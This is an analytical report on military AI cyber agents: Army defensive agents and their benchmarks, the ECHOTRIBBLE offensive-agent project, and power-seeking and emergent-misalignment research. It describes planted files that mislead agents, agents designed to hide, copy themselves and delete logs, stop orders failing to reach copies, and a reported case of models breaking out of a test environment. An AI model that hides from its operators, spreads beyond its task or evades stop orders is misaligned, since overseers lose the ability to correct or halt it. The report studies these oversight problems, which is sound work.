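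The target can also influence the report. Dotterrer and colleagues explain that language models process instructions and data as a single stream of text, so they cannot reliably distinguish a command from a document they are only supposed to read. A defender could plant a file that leads an agent to describe a military server as worthless, or a worthless server as the main target.

Asking a person to approve every step would not solve this because, as Burak Oktenli argued in a piece for the Modern War Institute at West Point, steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to serious harm. Oktenli would put a check outside the model, where no argument can override it, and have it abort any high-stakes action that is not authorized in time. Such a check could have stopped Claude from downloading the database before the review. But it depends on accurate information about the target, and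 if the agent supplies that information, the check can fail just as HACCS's rules would with a mislabeled medical device.

The approver therefore needs some evidence from a source other than the agent. Separate software could record every command in a log that the agent cannot edit, and an analyst could confirm who owns a machine before anyone approves an attack on it. If these checks took an hour at each of six decisions, they would add six hours, which is usually acceptable in a campaign that runs for days.

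## The US Army's defensive agents

In September 2016 a NATO research group started work on the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA), a program that would run on a military computer and fight hostile software there, mostly without human help. Scientists from 11 countries took part, according to *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (2019), and the US Army's research laboratory published the design. In 2026 the Army began using agents on its own network.

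### Machines that must defend themselves

*Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018) assumes that in a war malware will get into NATO's vehicles, drones and weapons. Specialists at a distant center could normally remove it, but in battle the enemy may jam the radio link, or a crew may keep radio silence to avoid detection. A vehicle's crew is unlikely to have the skill or time to hunt malware, and a drone has no crew. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Kott and Panico, 2018) makes the same argument about isolated sensors. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (Kott, 2023) points out that even a working link may not be trustworthy, because malware can fake the messages that pass over it.

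The agent would have five functions. It would work out the state of its computer from sensors and logs, plan a response, carry out the plan while checking its effects, exchange information with other agents or people when it could, and learn from the results. In the group's example, malware passes from maintenance equipment into a parked vehicle and starts looking for other systems to infect. The agent on the first system detects the search and warns the agents on the others. When the malware breaks into a second system, the agent there detects a changed file and raises another alert. The agent on the radio system then blocks all changes, so the malware cannot take over the radio. The agents isolate their systems and begin repairs.

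The group allowed an agent to delete or quarantine software only on its own computer and under set rules of engagement. The agent could copy itself to another friendly computer only in exceptional conditions. It had to hide, because the malware would try to destroy it, but hiding also makes an agent harder for its own side's technicians to check. The design requires the agent to report to its controllers on request, which it cannot do when the link is down.

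Kott and colleagues acknowledged that an agent might break the computer it was defending, but argued that commanders should weigh this risk against the death and destruction the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. If malware is about to crash a drone, it is better to let the agent act. But operators can usually reach the machines on the Army's main network, so poor communication links are rarely a reason for autonomy there, and the case for it rests on speed.

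Kott later argued that people who intervene while an agent is working will probably make things worse, like a passenger grabbing the wheel of a self-driving car in an emergency. In Kott's view, people should set the agent's goals, training and limits beforehand, then adjust them after watching how it behaves. The comparison assumes that the agent is already more capable than the person intervening, and tests so far give little support for that.

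### Training in simulated networks

Many experimental defenders use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator and adjusts itself to raise its score. Researchers compare these defenders in the CAGE challenges, public contests to protect a simulated network. The first two used a small company network and the third a network of drones, according to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023). In the fourth, a team of agents defends a company's network.

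In one early challenge, a defender lost 10 points for every step in which an attacker controlled the most important server. The winning entry, described in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), lost at most 8.09 points on average over 100 steps, less than the penalty for one such step. But it faced only three scripted attackers, one of which did nothing, and an attacker could still have taken the server in a few of the 1,000 games used to calculate each average.

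Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, tested the two standard defenders from the fourth challenge against a new attacker that had the same set of actions as the official one but moved faster toward causing damage. The defenders' losses rose about sixfold. Part of the increase would have occurred with any defender, because this attacker did more harm wherever it got in. The simulator also deducted a point for every order to restore a machine, even if it ignored the order because the agent was busy. These deductions made up 41 percent of one defender's losses in the official setting, although the contest's reward tables do not list them. Companies already use fixed rules to isolate machines automatically, but Rice and colleagues knew of no working network where a defender had learned its responses this way.

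Simulators also leave out much of what happens on a real network. In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) list slow logins, actions that only partly succeed, services that depend on one another and ordinary users' traffic. They avoided this problem by training a defender for three days on a test network of eight machines running real software, and roughly halved its losses compared with standard methods. On a military network, though, learning by trial and error would disconnect people who were trying to work.

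*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents trained in a simulator defended 37 virtual machines at a military test range in Sweden. An automated attacker had two hours to break in while simulated staff exchanged emails and opened files. The defender could shut machines down or disconnect them, and was penalized for what the attacker reached and for the service it interrupted. Five people with experience of reading logs did the same job. The table gives the average penalties, so lower is better.

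| Defender | Attacker who explores widely | Attacker who takes the shortest route |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| A fixed rule that acts on every alert | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Trained agent | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Agent trained with false alarms | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| People | 2,875 | 2,956 |

Against the exploring attacker, the best agent's losses were about a fifth lower than those from doing nothing, while the human defenders' were almost three quarters lower. Against the more direct attacker, doing nothing worked better than any agent and about as well as the human defenders. Most of the agents' losses came from disconnecting machines, often because of false alarms, which the humans were much better at recognizing. But only two or three people faced each attacker, and the attacks were slow, so people would do much worse against an intruder who needs only 30 seconds.

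Language models can reason about an unfamiliar attack without first practicing on a simulator. In *BlueSTAR*, Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) tested them on two ranges with real Windows networks and industrial equipment. They first fed raw logs to GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, and recorded its orders without carrying them out. Of its 469 orders, only 18 were correct, and 313 would have isolated the defender's own machine. In a shorter trial with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all 20 orders were wrong, and 11 would have cut off an important engineering workstation.

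The small model did far better after ordinary software had condensed the logs into a short list of suspicious accounts and machines. All four orders it then gave were correct. In the full system, fixed rules handle the clear cases and a language model handles the ambiguous ones. When an intruder used an administrator's stolen password, the full system saved all five protected files, while the rules alone saved none. These results are encouraging, but the attackers in these tests did not adapt to the defender's behavior, as a state's hackers would.

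### The wargame, Task Force Lexington and Project Griffin

On April 27, 2026, the Army brought executives from 14 technology companies to the Pentagon for a half-day wargame, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes the scenario, set in 2027, in which a crisis in the Indo-Pacific has grown into a cyberwar and an adversary's AI attacks military networks in waves, adapting arguably faster than human defenders could.

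Each executive suggested how to handle the crisis, and officers asked questions, but the exercise did not test whether agents could handle it. The scenario assumed that the attacks were too fast for people, and several of the executives' companies, including CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks, sell automated defenses. The wargame is therefore good evidence of what the Army wants, but not of whether it would work.

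Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, wrote down 19 lessons, none of which was a product. The biggest lesson was that the command had to decide how much risk from agents to accept. Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the secretary of the Army, suggested that the acceptable level might differ between peace and war. The Army began work on a "risk continuum" to set out how much autonomy agents should have in different situations. According to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, Eubank also said that the Army would fall further behind if AI merely assisted people.

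The same month, Eubank's command set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people who build and train agents for particular jobs, such as data engineer or network analyst. By August the command had 17 "agentic mission elements", according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*, and agents were searching the Pentagon's network every day. The agents train to the same standards as people in the same jobs. They first work in a sandbox, a closed test environment, while people watch and retrain them, and then move to the Army's part of the network. In October Eubank said none had strayed so far, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). By then the task force had planned a Cyber Protection Team made up entirely of agents.

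Eubank has said repeatedly that people make all decisions about risk. In August he said the command had not "turned any agents loose" to take risks themselves. In October he said all work had a human in the loop (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). But in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*, he described people as "in and on the loop", and Ceder reports that each team of agents checked in with its human team daily. A daily check does not amount to approving each action, though the command may also require approval for riskier steps.

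Eubank added that an agent could do in two days what took a human analyst six months. At that rate, a daily check would cover about three months of an analyst's work, so the reviewer would have to rely largely on a summary, like the operators who approved Claude's next steps in 2025.

Project Griffin is a separate effort to make agents respond to attacks as well as detect them. In AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*, Pugh said that they would act "in conjunction with a human operator, or perhaps in the future even autonomously", and acknowledged unsettled questions of policy and law. The Army received more than 100 submissions. In late October it announced that it had chosen Amazon Web Services, which had taken part in the wargame, and World Wide Technology, according to Harper (2026), in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*.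 The pilot is worth $2.6 million in total, a small sum next to the roughly $59 million in known contracts for DARPA's HACCS. World Wide Technology is working with a company called Crogl to connect agents to the tools and data that cyber teams use. (The Army also wants agents that can attack, as Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, reported.)

### More access than an intruder

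Defending a large network requires a great deal of access. The defender needs data from every machine, or it will miss intruders on the ones it can't see. It must be able to isolate machines to stop an attack. It also needs to control accounts, because an intruder with a stolen password can log in to another machine after the first is cut off. Finally, it must be able to install updates, or the next intruder can use the same vulnerability.

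Griffin's requirements cover much of this list. According to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*, the agents will read data from the Army's sensors and act through security tools such as Tychon and Microsoft Defender. Their seven kinds of action range from setting temporary firewall blocks to patching flaws. Patching here probably means installing a vendor's patches, not writing new ones as the systems in DARPA's contests did. Administrators would set how confident the agents must be before each level of response. The Army also wants a complete record of every action, a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions within seconds, and an undo function.

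An agent with all four kinds of access would start with far more power than most intruders ever get:

| | Intruder who has just broken in | Defending agent on its first day |
|---|---|---|
| Machines within reach | One, or a few | Every machine with the security tools |
| Privileges | Usually an ordinary user's | An administrator's |
| Need to hide | Constant | None, since staff expect its commands |
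| Getting new software onto machines | Must avoid detection | Uses the normal update system |

An army would start by giving such an agent the access that hackers such as Volt Typhoon's may work for months to get. Staff would also be slow to question the agent's commands, because it is meant to cut off machines and disable accounts. Anyone who took control of the agent would gain both advantages, much as NotPetya's makers did when they took over M.E.Doc's updates. In August, Wayne Sok, an Army product manager for cyber defense, warned companies that if adversaries attacked vulnerable agents, "now we're exposed".

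Software with such access can also do enormous damage by accident. CrowdStrike's Falcon runs deep inside Windows so that malware cannot easily switch it off, but a fault at that level can crash the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file describing new signs of attack. The file made Falcon look for 21 pieces of data when it had only 20, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed about 8.5 million computers by then, more than 100 times as many as Slammer infected. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

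The cause was a routine update, with no attacker or AI agent involved. CrowdStrike's own review found that a bug in its automatic check had let the update file through. The company had also sent the file to all its customers at once. Customers could delay new versions of Falcon, but not files of this kind, so many of them had probably delegated more than they realized.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. In most cases someone had to start each computer in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. Repairing 8.5 million computers at 15 minutes each would take about 2.1 million hours, or roughly 1,000 years of full-time work for one person. Griffin's undo function would also fail if an agent's patch stopped machines from starting, because a machine that is down cannot receive the command. A kill switch helps only the machines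 that the agent has not reached. CrowdStrike's update crashed about 1,800 computers a second on average, so even a switch that took ten seconds to work would have let another 18,000 crash.

If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1 percent of these computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. An hour is far too long to wait during an outbreak like Slammer, but few updates are that urgent. The same compromise would suit an agent, which could isolate a single machine immediately but would have to make any change to the whole network in stages.

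### Widening the agents' authority step by step

Eubank expects to give the agents more freedom as they learn, asking "how do we incrementally reduce the guardrails over time?" A governance board in Army Cyber Command decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. Kott also expected people to build trust in such agents gradually, by seeing what they did in many incidents and why.

This is a much better approach than giving an agent broad powers because it did well in a demonstration. The board can start with actions that are easy to reverse and stop if something goes wrong. Some failures would show up almost at once. For example, anyone reading the orders in the BlueSTAR dry run would have noticed that the model kept trying to cut off its own machine, and nobody would have lost service.

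The board can still misread a good record, because while people approve or correct an agent's work, the results reflect both the people and the agent. To find out how it would perform alone, the command would have to log the agent's original proposals and count the mistakes that reviewers caught.

Performance in peacetime may also be a poor predictor of performance in war. In the Swedish test, the activity of ordinary staff raised the best agent's losses against the direct attacker by about 80 percent. In the tests by Rice and colleagues, a change of attacker raised losses sixfold. A war would change both staff activity and the attacker's behavior at once. Units would move, staff would log in from new places at odd hours, and bombs would knock out machines that had always been online. The enemy would use methods it had been saving, and it would have had years to study how the agents react.

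As an invented example, suppose that in peacetime the staff of a network do 200 unusual but legitimate things a day, and that an agent wrongly isolates a machine in response to one in 1,000 of them. That is one mistake every five days, which an operator can easily fix. In the first week of a war, the staff might do 5,000 unusual things a day. If these were less like what the agent had seen before, and it wrongly isolated a machine in response to one in 100, it would make 50 mistakes a day, 250 times as many as in peacetime. The board could not have foreseen this increase from the peacetime record.

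Accepting more risk in wartime, as Pugh suggests the Army might, would make this problem worse. If commanders loosened the limits when a war began, the agents would suddenly get their widest powers in conditions where nobody had watched them use those powers. There is a case for loosening the limits, because a fast attack could do more harm in a war and fewer people would be free to review alerts. But the Army would need to rehearse the change. It could give agents their wartime authority for a week on a copy of a real network, with human opponents who adapt and half the staff suddenly working from somewhere else. It could then repeat the exercise on a small part of the live network.

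The board could also set the wartime powers to lapse after a few days unless a commander renewed them, so that they did not become permanent by default. It could allow agents to take more kinds of action without letting any one agent reach more machines. If an agent did well at one base, a second base could run its own copy with separate credentials. A faulty command at one base would then not reach the other, although both copies might still make the same mistakes.

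## ECHOTRIBBLE and American plans for offensive agents

While Army Cyber Command was training agents to defend its own network, it was looking for a company to build agents that could attack an enemy's. The project is code-named ECHOTRIBBLE. Biddle reported on it in The Intercept in October 2026, using documents that the command had circulated to potential contractors. One document, a list of questions and answers, described the project as "primarily focused" on offensive missions.

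Other details were already public. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the command's technology center and a nonprofit partner presented the project to 43 people from 29 organizations in Augusta, Georgia, on June 24, and that the slides are online. But the public summary mentions only neutralizing "threats/targets", which could also describe a defensive tool.

### What the Army wants the agents to do

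Operators would give an agent "predefined triggers" that determine what it attacks and where. The agent would then navigate the network on its own. It must "operate with minimal human oversight" in cloud systems, contested networks and air-gapped networks, which have no connection to other networks. Antipov (2026), in *Пентагон хочет использовать агентов с искусственным интеллектом против врагов*, points out that a person could carry the agent into an air-gapped network. Contractors carried Stuxnet into Natanz this way.

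In one example from the slides, the software starts on a laptop and searches the local network for other devices. It finds an iPad, a Windows 11 PC and an Apple desktop, and produces a version of itself tailored to each. DARPA's HACCS agents also had to move through unfamiliar networks, though their task was to disable malware. Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's article, adds that the ECHOTRIBBLE agents would report back as little as possible, hide any messages they had to send and delete themselves when finished.

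"Neutralizing" a target could mean disabling it completely, disabling it temporarily or "deleting the threat from the target". A commander would want to treat these differently, because a server disabled for an hour can be used again afterwards, but an erased one may need rebuilding. The last phrase probably means erasing an enemy's program or data, but it could mean removing malware from a machine that belongs to someone else.

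The project is at an early stage. Companies submitted 65 proposals, five presented theirs in October, and the Army picked one on October 8 without naming the winner. The June slides gave a prototype date of around November 23, about six months after the start of work. Because there was still no contract in October, six months of work would end in April 2027 at the earliest. There is no public evidence that the Army has used such an agent in a real operation.

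The published details do not cover who would approve an attack, which networks would be off limits, how many copies an agent could make or how operators would recall it. The contract may cover these points. The Army did not answer The Intercept's questions, including one about preventing accidental damage. *Documents Reveal Military Plan for Agentic AI That Hacks U.S. Adversaries* (Pearl, 2026) gives the project's official name as "Agentic C2 Framework Tool". "C2" is the military abbreviation for command and control, so the contractor may also have to build the link through which operators would stop the agents.

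Even with such a link, the agent gets harder to recall as it copies itself. Suppose a stop order has a 95 percent chance of reaching any one copy, and that the copies' connections fail independently. With 40 copies, the chance that the order reaches all of them is about 13 percent.

### Cyber Command's position on human oversight

Army Cyber Command supplies forces to US Cyber Command. In April 2026, Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, US Cyber Command's first chief AI officer, said that "we would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool", according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*. US Cyber Command was then testing different levels of human oversight.

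Novotny also said that existing military rules would protect civilians, without new ones for AI. He said the command would know about hospitals and schools before it trained a model to "go hack an entire country", and would test whether the model followed instructions. But knowing that a country has hospitals is not enough for an agent to identify which of the machines it encounters belong to them. If an agent chooses its route after launch, Pentagon lawyers cannot ask their usual questions beforehand about the machines along the way, because nobody knows yet which machines the agent will reach.

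An agent can navigate autonomously without breaking Novotny's promise, as long as a human is on the loop. Such supervision could work in a cloud network with a steady connection. In an air-gapped network, the operator cannot see or stop the agent, so the human is out of the loop. Infrequent reporting weakens supervision even where a connection exists. If an agent takes one step a minute and reports every six hours, each report covers 360 steps it has already taken.

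The promise may also cover only accidental releases, because Novotny went on to describe the failure as "Oops, we just turned something on". A commander who deliberately launches an agent under a signed order might consider the promise kept. DefenseScoop reported Lt. Gen. Eubank's statement in August that the Army had not turned any agents loose to take risks, but this does not settle the matter either, because it described the position "right now, today".

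The two positions therefore conflict directly when an agent is out of contact, and the Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE to work in those conditions.

### One mission under three arrangements

In this invented mission, an army wants to disable the server that assigns trains to an enemy's ammunition depots. It plans to attack on day 5 and keep the server down for two days. An agent starts on a railway contractor's laptop and needs 300 consequential steps to disable the server. Its quickest route runs through a hospital's computers, which the same contractor maintains, and it would switch off the hospital's security software to stay hidden there. The server turns out to schedule passenger trains as well. On day 4, the army captures the depots and no longer needs the attack.

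Suppose an operator takes ten minutes to approve a step and a commander takes two hours to review the final effect. Each contact with the agent has a 1 in 500 chance of revealing it, as in the earlier implant example.

| | Approval of each step | Approval of the final effect only | Approval of the mission only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time after launch | 50 hours | 2 hours | None |
| Chance that these contacts reveal the agent | 45% | 0.2% | None |
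| Route through the hospital | The operator can refuse it | The agent has already taken it when the commander reviews the attack | Possibly nobody ever learns of it |
| Passenger trains | The operator can stop and ask the commander | The commander can weigh them, if the agent reports them | Depends on the agent's rules or judgment |
| Cancellation on day 4 | The operator refuses the next step | The commander refuses the attack | Works only if a stop order arrives |

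Approving each step would protect the hospital best if the operator read every request carefully, but an operator who has to judge 300 of them will probably stop doing so. The army also faces an almost even chance that the mission will be discovered and fail.

Approving only the final effect is far less burdensome and leaves the decision to attack with the commander. If the link fails, the agent does nothing to the server. But the agent can do harm before anyone reviews its work, and a commander who thinks of the route to the server as just preparation may not ask about it.

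Approving only the mission is the only one of the three arrangements that works without a link. It also makes mistakes hard to investigate, especially if the agent deletes itself. If criminals broke into the hospital a week later, nobody could tell whether they got in because the agent had switched off the security software. The agent would have to send out a record before deleting itself, which conflicts with the requirement to report as little as possible.

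A compromise would be to require approval for the final effect and for each move into a network with a different owner. A mission that crossed four such boundaries would need five contacts, with a 1 percent chance of discovery, and the operator could keep the agent out of the hospital's network. This would give most of the protection of approving every action, with far fewer contacts, but it depends on the agent recognizing that it has reached someone else's network. For an air-gapped target, the commander could forbid the agent to leave the network where it was placed.

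### Mythos and the companies that supply AI

American agencies are also exploring offensive uses of commercial models. The NSA was one of the first 40 organizations with access to Anthropic's Mythos, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. It first tried the model on its own systems, then began testing Microsoft's systems for flaws. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were inside the agency to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) notes that it was unclear whether they took part in live operations or only set up the model.

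The NSA's access to Mythos has been unstable. Later in June, parts of the agency lost Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). In August, The New York Times reported that the agency had permission to use versions of Mythos experimentally. Antipov (2026), in *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic*, relays that the NSA was testing American military networks and looking for weak points in the infrastructure of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

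Both newspapers relied on unnamed sources, and the trade press mostly repeats their reports. The reports make it likely that the NSA is exploring Mythos for offense, but neither newspaper shows that the model has carried out an operation, with or without approval. Analysts can look for weak points in a foreign power company without entering its network, by studying a copy of its software.

The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company had asked for guarantees that the government would not use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether the guarantee on weapons would cover an agent like ECHOTRIBBLE. The Intercept calls the planned agents autonomous weapons, but a government lawyer could argue that the term means drones and missiles.

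A supplier's conditions would constrain Cyber Command less if it could switch suppliers. Novotny said that the command was building systems that let operators change models freely, even to an open-source one made in China. If one model refused a task, they could try another. But models make different mistakes, so the command would have to repeat its tests after each change.

Just Security reported that the Pentagon announced agreements in May with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, to make their AI available on classified systems. These agreements are much broader than hacking, and they are not evidence that any of the eight has agreed to build an offensive agent. In August a presidential memorandum ordered a program for approved companies to carry out cyber operations, under federal control, against foreign criminal groups. The memorandum does not rule out using AI agents,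 which would mean delegating the companies' new authority to software.

### The military case and the critics

Soldiers at keyboards have done most of the Army's offensive cyber work so far, so the number of trained operators limits the number of operations. Ten operators working 40 hours a week could supervise eight missions like the invented one if they had to approve each step, or 200 if they reviewed only the final effects. This is a strong argument against approving every step. The argument for approving only the mission is much weaker, because that would save just two more hours per mission. Lawyers and intelligence officers would still have to check every target beforehand.

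Speed matters to attackers too, because a target may patch a flaw before they can use it. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues that human decisions are fine for routine work but not in contested environments, and describes adversaries who now turn newly disclosed flaws into attacks within hours. The need for speed is a good reason to automate the break-in, but once the agent is inside, the final effect can usually wait until a commander approves it.

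Supporters also argue that adversaries will do the same. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* reports that this was the NSA's rationale for using Mythos. A former senior official told The New York Times that giving up the model would amount to unilateral disarmament. China's leaders can make the same argument about the United States. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure and wrote of a new phase of "fully automated attack and defense". Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

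Known Chinese practice gives only limited support for removing human approval. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude did most of the work even though people still approved the important decisions. The agents that attacked Taiwan may have had more freedom.

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, told The Intercept that giving autonomous AI systems a mandate to "neutralize threats" is "incredibly dangerous" because of the ways current AI is known to fail. Krueger founded an organization that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, but recent events support Krueger's point that AI systems have attacked computers they were not meant to target. This summer, for example, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into other organizations' systems while pursuing a narrow evaluation task.

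Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security company Abundant, warned that an agent could cause harm even if it did exactly what its operators wanted. An enemy may have hidden its command and control inside an American water utility, and an agent that traced it there could take down the utility too. Just Security adds that an out-of-control agent could interfere with other American cyber operations or provoke a military response.

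William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told The Intercept that public AI systems lack the deep knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognize a bad idea. This seems only partly right, since current models can identify a hospital and explain why nobody should attack one. The harder problem is local knowledge, such as knowing that a badly labeled server in a contractor's office keeps a hospital running. A soldier might not know that either but, unlike an agent ordered to stay silent, can stop and ask a colleague.

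## When gaining power is the task: offensive missions and misaligned AI

The kind of agent the Army wants under ECHOTRIBBLE would have to take control of other people's computers, stay in them, hide and spread. Long before anyone could build one, AI safety researchers described the same behavior as a danger sign. They expected it from misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers or operators did not intend. They call it power-seeking, which means acquiring access, resources or the ability to keep running, all of which would help with almost any goal.

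### Why power helps with almost any goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems would show certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the published version of a 2008 talk, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot resists being switched off because it can't play chess when it is off. More resources would help it play, so it breaks into other machines, copies itself and steals what it needs. It does this without being programmed to value its survival or to dislike people.

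The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the claim more general in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same intermediate aims, because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals. Such aims include staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more capable and acquiring resources. Even an agent with a modest goal may keep pursuing them. In one of Bostrom's examples, an agent meant to make 32 paperclips has already done so but keeps acquiring resources to check the count again. A hacking agent ordered to keep a server down might likewise keep taking over machines to be surer that the server stays down.

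Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. They described an agent's world as a finite set of states, each with a reward, and actions that lead from one state to another. They defined the power of a state s as

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most long-run reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start. E is the average over many possible sets of rewards. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. A state is therefore powerful if an agent starting there could do well at many different goals.

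Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the agent can settle in either of two states, its power is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With n such states to choose from, its power is n/(n + 1), so ten states give about 0.91 and a hundred give 0.99.

The theorem concerns which action the best strategy would take when the same set of rewards is assigned to the states in every possible order. If one action leaves the agent with a copy of all the options that another action offers, and perhaps more, then it is the better choice in at least as many of these assignments as the other action. For example, an agent might be able to settle in any of ten states with different rewards, one of which is being shut down. Shutdown has the highest reward in a tenth of the assignments.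 In the rest, an agent that cares about its average reward over unlimited time does best by avoiding shutdown.

The theorem applies only to an agent that always chooses optimally in a finite, fully observable world with the right symmetries. Real AI systems do not meet these conditions. Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to hold more widely but acknowledged that they did not yet know when an agent that gains power in their sense would take it away from others. They also pointed out that developers usually try to choose good rewards, whereas the theorem gives every shuffle equal weight.

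Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent may not pursue something even if it would be useful. Thorstad would find more money useful but would not rob a bank, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Even an agent that seeks some power may not seek enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large group of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. Counting states as the theorem does would imply that most agents tend to enter Dreamland. If they would instead recognize that Dreamland is effectively shutdown and avoid it, then counting states is a poor guide to their behavior.

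These are good reasons not to use the theorem to predict what a particular AI system will do. They matter less for an offensive mission, because the operators ask the AI to gain power, so nobody has to derive power-seeking from an unrelated goal such as chess. Thorstad's point about degree still applies, though, since the operators ask for control of one network, not the world.

### What the mission rewards

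The stages of an offensive operation match the behavior that Omohundro and Bostrom described quite closely:

| Part of the operation | What the operators want | The same behavior in a misaligned system |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining an administrator's privileges | Control of the target's machines | Taking control that nobody gave it |
| Persistence | Access that survives restarts and new passwords | Making itself hard to switch off |
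| Concealment | Defenders who notice nothing | Hiding from people who would correct it |
| Lateral movement | A route to the target | Copying itself to more machines |
| Using strangers' devices as relays | Cover for the attack | Acquiring resources |
| Ignoring stop orders that defenders have forged | A mission that continues | Refusing to let anyone change its goals |

An obedient agent hides from the enemy and reports to its operators. A misaligned one would also act against its operators and hide from them.

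The concern about offensive agents can be set out as an argument:

1. An offensive mission rewards an agent for gaining control, staying, hiding and spreading.
2. Its operators therefore cannot treat this behavior as a sign of misalignment.
3. Training an agent to behave this way may make it do so in other settings.
4. A wartime agent already has hacking tools, targets and a reason to keep its actions secret.
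5. Therefore, if such an agent is misaligned, its operators are likely to find out later, and it can do more harm, than with an agent that does ordinary work.

The claim about rewards is true only up to a point. A mission needs a certain amount of access, and any more makes discovery more likely, so a sensible commander wants an agent that takes as little as possible. Whether the agent learns this depends on how its developers score it in training. If they score it by the number of machines it controls after an hour, they teach it to take more access than a mission needs. They could instead reward it for disabling the right server and deduct points for every other machine it accesses.

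### Telling obedience from misalignment

How much a piece of behavior reveals depends on how much more often misaligned agents show it than obedient ones do:

odds after = odds before × P(behavior if misaligned) / P(behavior if obedient)

Suppose that one agent in 100 is misaligned. On ordinary office work, a misaligned agent secretly creates an administrator's account half the time, and an obedient one does so once in 1,000 times. If an agent creates such an account, the probability that it is misaligned rises from 1 percent to about 83 percent, and any sensible office would switch it off. On an offensive mission, both kinds of agent might create the account nine times out of ten. The operators then learn nothing from seeing it, and the probability stays at 1 percent. (All these numbers are invented.)

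Operators can still look for behavior that the mission does not call for. An agent might enter a network that is not on its target list, stay after an order to withdraw, or leave something out of its report. Suppose obedient agents enter an unlisted network by mistake on one mission in 200, and misaligned agents enter one deliberately on one mission in four. A single case would then raise the probability that an agent is misaligned from 1 percent to about 34 percent, which is enough to justify stopping it and investigating.

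Operators would therefore still have some warning signs, and the argument goes too far if it denies this. But operators have to be able to see those signs, and agents that rarely report and then delete themselves, as the Army wants, would leave little evidence of whether they obeyed. Operators could look for some evidence before launch, for example by ordering the agent to withdraw halfway through an exercise on a copy of a network. This would catch an agent that ignores such orders, but not one that recognizes an exercise and behaves differently on a real mission.

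### Whether bad behavior spreads

The best-known evidence that narrow training can change a model's behavior elsewhere comes from an experiment that Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on a small set of examples in which users asked for programming help and the assistant gave them insecure code without warning them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this spread of bad behavior emergent misalignment.

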